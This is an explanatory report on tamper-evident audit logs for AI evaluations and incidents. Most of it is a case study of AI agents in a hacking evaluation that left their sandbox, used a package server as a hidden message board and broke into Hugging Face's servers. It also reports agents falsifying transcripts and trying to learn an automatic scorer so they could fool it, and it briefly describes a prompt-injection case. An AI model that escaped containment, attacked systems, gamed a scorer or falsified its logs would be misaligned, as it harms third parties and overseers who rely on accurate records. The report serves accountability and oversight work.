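# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI safety incidents and capability evaluations

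## What an immutable audit log is and what it can prove

An audit log is a chronological record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the record's author can check what happened. For companies that build advanced AI models, the main events to record are tests of what a model can do and incidents in which a model does something it should not. People call a log "immutable" when nobody, including the organisation that keeps it, can change or delete an old entry without leaving a detectable trace. The term is slightly misleading, because someone with enough access can nearly always overwrite or destroy stored data, but if the log is well built, other people will be able to tell that this has happened.

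In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as any chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result. Writers on AI use the two terms more or less interchangeably, but an outsider investigating an evaluation or an incident needs a record that meets the stricter definition.

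### Audit logs and developers' logs

Nearly all software keeps logs. Programmers add code that prints a message when something breaks, so that whoever has to fix the fault can find it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out a design for controlling AI agents (models that act through software tools) inside a company, and it distinguishes these logs from audit records by who will read them. Developers read ordinary logs while dealing with a fault, and can tolerate loosely structured text and missing lines. Audit records are for auditors, regulators and incident responders, who may read them long afterwards and may see only part of the material.

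Tallam derives four requirements from this. Every record must follow one fixed format so that readers can search and compare records. The system must record every decision automatically, without relying on programmers to remember to log it. A cryptographic binding must expose any later alteration. Each record must also carry enough context that a reader with only some of the records can narrow down what the system could have done, including whether a record is missing or nothing happened.

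The most ambitious requirement is a record for every decision. Tallam calls such records complete by construction, but this holds only if every action passes through the component that writes them, and Tallam concedes that many agent systems allow such a component at only some of the necessary points. By contrast, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Its recorder protects only the events that reach it.

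An audit log records approvals and waivers in the same sequence as technical events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that experiment-tracking tools store settings, datasets and scores, but often omit who approved a change and on what conditions. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators then have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to work out which version was live and who had authorised it.

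### Preventing a change and revealing one

"Immutable" covers three kinds of protection. Write-once storage prevents entries from being overwritten or deleted, either permanently or for a set period. Tamper-resistant storage makes changes difficult, for instance by allowing only one program to write to the file, and only by adding lines. Tamper-evident records are mathematically structured so that a later check will reveal a change, but they do nothing to prevent one.

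According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), operating systems routinely restrict who can write to their logs, while most agents use a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Restricting access would be an improvement, but it does little against the owner of the machine, who can change the permissions or replace the whole log. Tamper evidence can catch even the owner, but only if somebody else holds something to compare the log with. Otherwise, the owner can alter the log and regenerate the evidence to match.

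### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that an algorithm computes from data of any ordinary length. *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard for hash algorithms, specifies hashes of 160 to 512 bits, so even a thousand-page transcript has a hash about a line long. Any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to data that would produce it, or find two different files with the same hash. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree on a lease, and the tenant writes down the file's hash that day. If the landlord later produces a copy with a higher rent, its hash will not match the tenant's note, though the mismatch will not show which clause changed. The check works only because the tenant kept the note. A landlord who held both the lease and the only copy of the hash could have replaced both.

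A digital signature ties data to a signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists its uses as detecting unauthorised changes, confirming who signed, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party. If the landlord signed the lease file, the tenant can take it to court and the landlord cannot easily disown it. The signature does not make the contents true. Anyone who holds the key, including a thief, can sign a false statement, or rewrite an old one and sign it again. Quantum computers also threaten older signature schemes, which is a problem for logs that someone may need to check decades from now. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two new standards in August 2024 for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

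### Capability events and safety incidents

A capability event is an evaluation, a result, a threshold decision or a release decision that bears on what an AI model can do. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model can break into a protected network unaided, finds that it succeeds in a third of its attempts, and decides that this score crosses the threshold for tighter access under the laboratory's own rules. The test, the score and the decision are separate events, which may happen weeks apart and involve different people. A log that records only the score omits the decision, which is what an outsider is most likely to dispute.

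A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing it, or acted outside its authorised scope. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident arose from a capability evaluation, so incidents and evaluations can overlap, and an organisation that records them in unconnected logs may divide the record of a single event.

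### Who might want to change a record

How much protection a log needs depends on whom it has to withstand. Five parties have both a conceivable reason and some means.

| Party | Possible reason | What the party can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | A bad result could delay a release or bring in a regulator | Usually everything: software, storage and signing keys |
| An employee | To hide a mistake, such as a badly configured test | Whatever the job gives access to |
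| An intruder | To erase the signs of a break-in | Whatever systems the intruder has taken over |
| The AI agent | Planted instructions, or training that rewarded getting round checks | Any file its tools can write to |
| The custodian, who physically holds the log | Pressure from the developer, or a failure of its own to cover up | The stored copy |

An intruder can act through the same agent whose actions are being logged. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence of the takeover, and reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre wants logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

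Agents raise a second difficulty, because the software that runs an agent usually writes the record of what the agent did. This software, called the harness, passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave one harness a hash chain over its own record, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

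Entries can also go missing without anyone tampering with the log, so an auditor cannot infer bad faith from a gap alone. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, and in one set of 28 runs found 19 whose records lacked tool calls the model had made. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and stored neither the reply nor the rejection. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did.

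### Integrity, completeness, independence and readability

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. It is independent if the party it describes does not control it. It is readable if the people entitled to use it can obtain, search and understand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this last property in its principle of auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did.

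A log can have integrity without showing an inspector what happened. Suppose a laboratory runs a hacking test on a new model four times on a closed network. The model stays on the network in three runs but reaches the open internet in the fourth. The engineer on duty takes this for a fault in the set-up and discards the run before the software logs it. The log now holds three chained and signed entries, and an inspector finds that every hash and signature is valid. But the fourth run is missing, the team under inspection writes the log and holds the signing key, and the entries are internal codes pointing to transcripts the inspector has no permission to open. The laboratory can truthfully say that nobody has altered the log, but the inspector still doesn't know whether the model ever reached the internet.

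*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, under a simple model, that stronger cryptography cannot reveal actions that the audited party never logged. In this model, the party writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. Take the claim that an agent had valid permission for every email it sent. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sent a third without permission, which was left out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and even copies of the chain's state held by an outsider don't change this result, because they cover only the entries that the audited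 party submitted.

The proof also shows that a single authenticated email is enough to refute a safety claim, provided that a complete list of permissions contains none for that email. Clean entries, however many, cannot support the claim without separate evidence that the entries cover everything. Similarly, financial auditors have long tested whether recorded transactions occurred and, as a separate question, whether the books are complete, which they check by tracing transactions from outside sources into the books.

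Zhao's model rules out fabricated entries, although the harness in *Hearsay* produced them on demand. It also uses a loose standard of independence, treating a mail gateway as an independent source when another team in the same company runs it. That seems fair for judging whether the agent or its own team behaved properly, but the gateway is not independent for judging the company's conduct, because the company controls both teams. A log is independent only relative to a particular party, so anyone who claims that a log is independent should name that party.

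Careful reading is a poor substitute for a tamper-evident log. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 agent records in one place and asked AI models and human annotators to identify the altered copies. The best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while the human majority verdict flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had screened the alterations for subtlety, so cruder tampering would presumably be easier to spot. They also examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models read the code for that survey, but a second company's model reassessed all sixteen frameworks and also found none.

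### What accountability needs beyond a record

Even a log with all four properties is not enough to hold anyone accountable. Drawing on earlier work, Ojewale and colleagues argue that accountability also requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them (an internal review, a regulator, or a court), and the possibility of consequences.

A log can help with the first of these if its entries name people. In the design Ojewale and colleagues propose, every approval records the owner of the decision, the reasons, the scope and any conditions. An entry that reads "release approved" identifies no one if it was made from an account that a whole team shares. Named accounts have limits too. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a chat interface logs a confirmation under a user's account before an agent emails a document outside the firm. The entry is evidence that the interface registered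 a confirmation for that account, but no log entry can settle whether the person understood what the agent was about to send or meant to allow it. A sequence of entries also doesn't establish cause. As Ojewale and colleagues concede, it shows the order of events, and people still have to work out why they happened.

The power to ask questions and impose consequences comes from law, contract or company rules, not from the log. Suppose the laboratory's log had been perfect, with a fourth entry giving the engineer's name and the time the run was discarded. The entry would still have gone unread if nobody outside the team had the right to ask why the run was discarded, or if no answer could have led to consequences for the laboratory.

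## What investigators could and could not learn from the records of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explained in its technical report that August that it ran the test without the safeguards on its public products to find out the most the models could do.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that the internal server that supplied their software packages also let them leave messages for one another and eventually reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,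 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the server as a message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and copied private code and data.

At first neither company knew whose agents these were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes the attacker's model as unknown. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials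 during its response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Each company could therefore check its findings against records that the other had kept separately.

### Three sets of records

| Record | Holder | Contents | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's reasoning, its actions and their results | About 1,300 reviewed, out of tens of thousands of runs |
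| Message-board dump | OpenAI | Entries that agents left on the package server | 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files |
| Attack log | Hugging Face | Actions recovered from an outside machine, matched with Hugging Face's own platform logs | About 17,600 actions |

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their evidence was the first two records, which OpenAI held.

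Hugging Face compiled the third, partly through luck. The agents had taken over a machine belonging to neither company and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The 17,600 actions are the ones it could recover, so the true total may be higher.

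Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two companies' versions aren't fully independent. But Hugging Face had already analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by 16 July, four days before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI. Most of its log therefore presumably didn't depend on OpenAI's help.

There were too many records for people to read. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data for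 an early draft of one figure, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but say they might not have detected it.

Investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This reading seems better supported, since a log of actions can show that an agent opened a file but not what it hoped to find there. Access to the reasoning did not produce agreement, however, as OpenAI had the same transcripts and its report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to find or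 steal solutions.

### What was missing from the records

The first gap came from how OpenAI selected the transcripts. It gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 when they arrived and about 200 more at their request, all found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents that had written three of them. OpenAI searched harder and found the writers of six, then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

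The transcripts that OpenAI had first selected covered less than a third of the relevant activity. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that OpenAI chose them to mislead, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to look at a wider set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for the message board's name in runs between 7 and 13 July. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could then trace for the first time who had written and read which messages, and they substantially rewrote their report.

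The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They included an approximate start and end for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, such as when it checked its computer's date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches that have few of them. OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions as a further check, so at least some of the missing information existed somewhere in its systems.

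Most transcripts were also missing small pieces of activity. The agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the record and of the agent's memory. Two messages in a later sample came from an agent that saw its own posts on the board and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts stopped early. One agent's message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets alone removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, although OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

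The message dump has a different weakness. Agents may have been able to edit or delete messages for up to a week before OpenAI collected them on 20 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had forged administrator credentials for the package server on 13 July, and on 19 July they gained control of the wider system it ran on. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to alter messages but saw none succeed. They think a material change is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July.

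The dump also did not include messages that agents passed through other parts of the same server or through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the dump holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the server. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

### The check of 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues tested how complete the wider set of transcripts was. They randomly selected 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for where each was written. It found the exact action for 93. For another six, it found either an agent that had probably or clearly written the message or a script that had posted it, but not the exact action. It could not trace the remaining message.

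The investigators conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, since 99 of the 100 messages were traced to one of them. They also conclude that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of that activity, because some of what those agents did is missing. The sample is small, so a result of 93 in 100 is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. Even 86% would be a great improvement on the first set.

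The message board gave investigators the separate evidence that a claim of completeness needs, partly by accident. The agents created it for their own purposes, but investigators could use it as a list of what should appear in the transcripts. This check cannot detect what is missing from both records, such as an agent that attacked without posting anything, or a message deleted before 20 July whose author's transcript was also absent. OpenAI also supplied both records. A stronger test would match the transcripts with the attack log kept by Hugging Face, a separate company.

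### The terms on which investigators saw the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

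The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and reasoned, how they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded several matters that an outsider might want to know about:

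- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the investigators' private report. It also withheld some technical details as intellectual property, including part of the method for estimating how much activity the resets had erased. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models that they value at roughly $400,000.

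Critics object that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the period and agreed on the questions with METR and Redwood, so they did not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure a few days later, which was arguably as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. Outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI respond and validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI and its lawyers. OpenAI could also cut the investigators' text, and it decides whether to invite METR and Redwood next time, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate an air accident.

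Wijk and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote. They write that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators also call the exercise an "excellent precedent". While its own investigation was still running, OpenAI gave them access to over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. When they reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI brought them back and supplied more. It also raised their analysis limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. Without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the transcripts contained.

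The critics are right about the terms, but the investigators still seem to have exercised independent judgement on evidence that they did not control. They reported that the first transcripts OpenAI selected missed most of the relevant activity, which a captured investigator would probably have left out. Their statement about redactions gives readers some assurance about what OpenAI cut, but not about the questions that the agreement ruled out.

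Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code excerpts. It includes a hypothetical message instead of any of the real ones that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account is a few pages shorter but includes specific code and evidence from its systems.

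### Early signals that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's report does contain a detailed timeline, and it shows that the company had relevant information well before the attack.

Agents first left messages for one another on the package server on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't say whom that team told.

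On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network scanning. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. By then agents had held administrator access to the server for a day, but OpenAI did not discover this until July.

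On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the server and it went down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained full control. This time OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. The next day it reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server, and by 11 July they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

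Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's plan of action largely responds to this failure. It covers tighter isolation of research systems, changes to how OpenAI trains its models, wider monitoring of their written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents. The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams on call for the most severe alerts cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A new protocol will also define which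 behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop an evaluation. Had these rules applied on 27 June, responders would have been expected to pause the evaluation unless they could show the alert was false, instead of letting it continue by default, as they apparently did.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing, but it is OpenAI's own assessment, made after the event. The plan focuses on noticing and stopping bad behaviour. It does not commit OpenAI to keeping the underlying records tamper-evident or to giving evidence of them to anyone outside the company.

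### What tamper-evident logging would have changed

If OpenAI had sent an outside party an hourly list of the runs it had started and a hash of each transcript so far, from the start of the evaluation, the investigators would have known when they arrived on 29 July how many runs there were and that 80 transcripts were a small fraction of them. The list wouldn't have shown which runs mattered, but they could have drawn their own sample on the first day. Instead, it took until the third visit, more than two weeks later, to establish what the 80 transcripts covered. They could also have checked each transcript against its hash. Without the hashes, they had only OpenAI's assurance that it had redacted nothing and the fact that they hadn't noticed any redactions.

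Similar evidence would have helped with the message board. If the package server had sent a record of every write and deletion to a machine the agents could not access, and hashes of that record had been stored outside OpenAI, investigators could have tested whether the dump of 20 July matched what agents had posted a week earlier. They might then have been able to answer yes or no instead of "Unlikely, but we cannot rule it out." With hashes alone, they could have detected a changed message but not restored it, so they would also have needed the record itself.

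Better logging could close some of the gaps, with or without cryptography. Timestamps on every action, which don't require hashes, would have spared the investigators their work with 139,000 test cases. Keeping the activity lost in container resets depends on where the recorder runs, because a hash can protect only what a system has stored. Hashes also would not have caught entries that were false from the start, as the *Hearsay* experiments showed.

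Tamper-evident logs would not have changed the terms of access. OpenAI could still have set the dates, agreed the questions and cut the text. An outside party holding only hashes would have known that transcripts from 14 to 19 July existed, but would have had no right to read them.

A tamper-evident log would probably not have prevented the attack, because the alert of 27 June reached the people it was meant for and they understood much of what it showed. The log would have preserved a reliable record of what they knew and advised, which might matter a great deal to a court or a regulator. Schneier on Security asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Better records would give prosecutors firmer evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and when, but prosecutors would still have to decide whether to bring a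 case.

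## Choosing which evaluations, decisions and incidents to record

An organisation has to decide in advance which events its audit log will contain, and the list has to include judgements that change nothing. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym evaluation. The agents continued their tasks, so software that logs only technical changes would not have recorded the advice, though a regulator might well ask about it first.

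### Events in the life of a model

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose begins before a model exists. It records the source of each part of the training data, how the developer filtered it, and the approval to start a large training run, then continues through evaluation, release and everyday use. Existing software can produce most of the technical entries. For example, a training program can write one whenever it saves a copy of the model, and a deployment tool can write one whenever a new version goes live.

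Their list includes an event called "Evaluation", which carries the results, but none for an evaluation that someone has planned or a run that someone has stopped. A bank that wants to know which version of its chatbot was live in March can manage without them. In a test of dangerous capabilities the gap is serious, because a developer can get rid of an unwelcome run before it produces a result. A log for capability events and safety incidents needs at least these entries:

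| Event | What the entry should contain | What a later reader could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation planned | Model version, tasks, number of runs, scoring rule, threshold | What did the developer set out to measure? |
| Run started | Run number, settings, time | How many attempts were there? |
| Run aborted | Who stopped it, why, and the results so far | Did someone discard a bad result? |
| Result | Outcome of each task, link to the transcript | Does the published figure match? |
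| Scoring rule changed | Old rule, new rule, who changed it and why | Had that person already seen results? |
| Threshold judged crossed or not crossed | Decider, reason, results relied on | Who made the call, and on what evidence? |
| Safeguard waived | Which safeguard, for what purpose, until when | Did the exception cover what happened? |
| Release approved | Version, permitted users, conditions | Did the company release the version it had tested? |
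| Incident detected | Time, source of the alert, systems affected | When did the company first know? |
| Incident escalated | Who told whom, and what they passed on | Did the people with power to act know? |
| Incident closed | Decision, evidence, remaining tasks | Did anyone fix the cause? |

Several of these entries would have helped the investigators in July. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards on its public products, and a waiver entry could have shown who agreed to that and whether they assumed the agents had no route to the internet. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, and an escalation entry would have named the people the team told. The restart of the cyber evaluations on 7 July should also have had its own approval, with the evidence that the agents could no longer use their old routes.

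Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to record the logging policy itself, including how long the developer keeps its records. Otherwise the developer could switch off part of the log before an awkward test and switch it back on afterwards, and a reader would assume nothing had happened in between.

### Decisions by people

A program can log a score automatically, but people have to record what they concluded from it. If nobody writes down the reason for a decision at the time, the people involved will have to reconstruct it after they know the outcome, and they may have a strong incentive to make it sound better than it was.

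Ojewale and colleagues define three event types for human decisions. An *Approval* authorises something, such as the use of a data set or a wider release. A *RiskWaiver* permits a departure from the usual controls within a stated time or scope. An *Attestation* is a statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Staff enter all three through a small program that prompts them for details, so a compliance officer can add to the same log as the engineers' software without writing code.

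A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold does not quite fit any of the three entry types. Someone could file it as an attestation, but it is better to give threshold decisions their own type and require an entry whichever way the decision goes. That entry may be the only trace of a finding that the model did not cross the threshold, whereas a finding that it did will usually lead to other events, such as tighter access.

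In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) study how to divide responsibility when groups of AI agents or robots cause harm. In their account, an auditor can analyse an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, provided that the duty to act was already on record. Similarly, a reader of an evaluation log will notice a missing threshold decision only if an earlier entry recorded a deadline for making it.

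In Du and Chen's design, every message also cites the earlier messages it acts on, and they treat the citation as an admission by the message's author. Decision entries could work the same way. A manager who judges that a model is below the threshold would have to list the results she relied on, and an auditor could compare her list with the results that existed.

A drawback of requiring reasons is that people who expect a lawyer to read them may write only "risk acceptable". Citations are harder to keep vague, so a log should probably require them even if the reasons turn out to be thin.

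### The fields of an entry

The schema from Ojewale and colleagues has twelve fields and marks only the signature as optional. The right-hand column below shows their values for one test run in which a model solved 4 of 20 hacking tasks.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | A unique label for the entry | 9 |
| `timestamp` | Date and time in a standard internet format | 5 March, 16:40 UTC |
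| `system` | The software in which the event took place | The laboratory's evaluation runner |
| `actor` | The person or program behind the event | The runner's own account |
| `event_type` | The kind of event | Evaluation |
| `model_id` | The exact version of the model | Version 7, checkpoint 31 |
| `dataset_id` | The data involved | Version 2 of the hacking tasks |
| `deployment_id` | The live installation, if there is one | None |
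| `details` | Anything specific to this kind of event | 4 of 20 tasks solved |
| `prev_hash` | The hash of the entry before | Hash of entry 8 |
| `curr_hash` | A hash of this entry and `prev_hash` together | Hash of entry 9 |
| `sig` | A digital signature | The runner's signature |

The three identifiers in the middle let an auditor find every record about one model, data set or installation and put those records in order. They suit a company that deploys models in products. The schema has no field that links an evaluation run to its plan or to the other runs under that plan. A developer could put the plan number in `details`, but that field is free-form, so an auditor could not count on finding it there.

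Ojewale and colleagues describe profiles, which add required fields and rules for a particular sector. In their example, a profile for high-risk systems requires an approval before any deployment is complete. A profile for capability evaluations could require a plan number, a run number, the version of the harness and the scoring rule. It could also require every run to belong to a plan and to end in either a result or an abort. Software can check these rules, so it would detect a missing entry without anyone reading the whole log.

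### Other proposals for what to record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard. In Sharif's format, each record describes one step by an agent, such as a tool call, a decision, or the handing of a task to another agent. Each record has twelve mandatory fields, including the outcome and the session to which the step belongs.

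The most useful field for evaluations is `record_phase`, which shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lacked it. Programmers who had built on that version pointed out that a log written entirely after the event could meet the specification without giving any evidence that a check had ever blocked anything. Under the August version, software must record a decision to refuse an action before the action would have run. In high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent needs one record for the permission and, normally, another for the result. Logging a planned evaluation similarly records what the developer intended before anyone knows the result.

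Sharif's format records little of the developer's own conduct. Its "decision" records concern the agent's choices, and a person appears mainly when the agent refers something to them or they override it. Sharif advises identifying that person by a role or pseudonym, for privacy, so an investigator would need a separate list of who held which role. The field that names the underlying model is optional, but it would have to be compulsory for a capability evaluation. A separate draft on the IETF's site calls for records that link what a user intended, which agent delegated work to which, who authorised it, and what the agents then did.

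The auditability guidance from a May 2026 international meeting on AI safety in Singapore covers more of the agent's reasoning. Besides inputs, tool calls and outputs, it recommends that developers record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. An evaluator would want to know if a model considered cheating on a test and decided against it, but that model may take exactly the same actions as one that never considered cheating.

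*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists 18 kinds of information that could help an investigator explain an incident, and matches each with the causes it could help identify. It divides these causes into three groups: faults in how the developer built or trained the system, conditions in which the agent was working, and errors in how the agent handled the task. Only five kinds of information help with all three groups: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, metadata such as timestamps, the system's exact configuration, and access to the model itself. The last two are mainly useful for re-running the incident.

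Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public account does not show whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults may need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues accept, however, that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

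They also ask developers to log changes to each model version and to record the state of every tool before, during and after an agent uses it. The tool records would have mattered in July, because the package server was a tool and its changing state served as the message board.

### Why a bare score is not enough

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three figures for the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The figures are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest presumably counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. METR calls the figures not robust, but a company could still quote any of them as the result. If the company's own rules required tighter security at 40 hours, the choice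 of scoring rule would determine whether the model had reached that threshold.

A score can also depend on the harness. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works). The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. The higher score is arguably more relevant for judging danger, since tests for danger usually aim to find the most a model can do.

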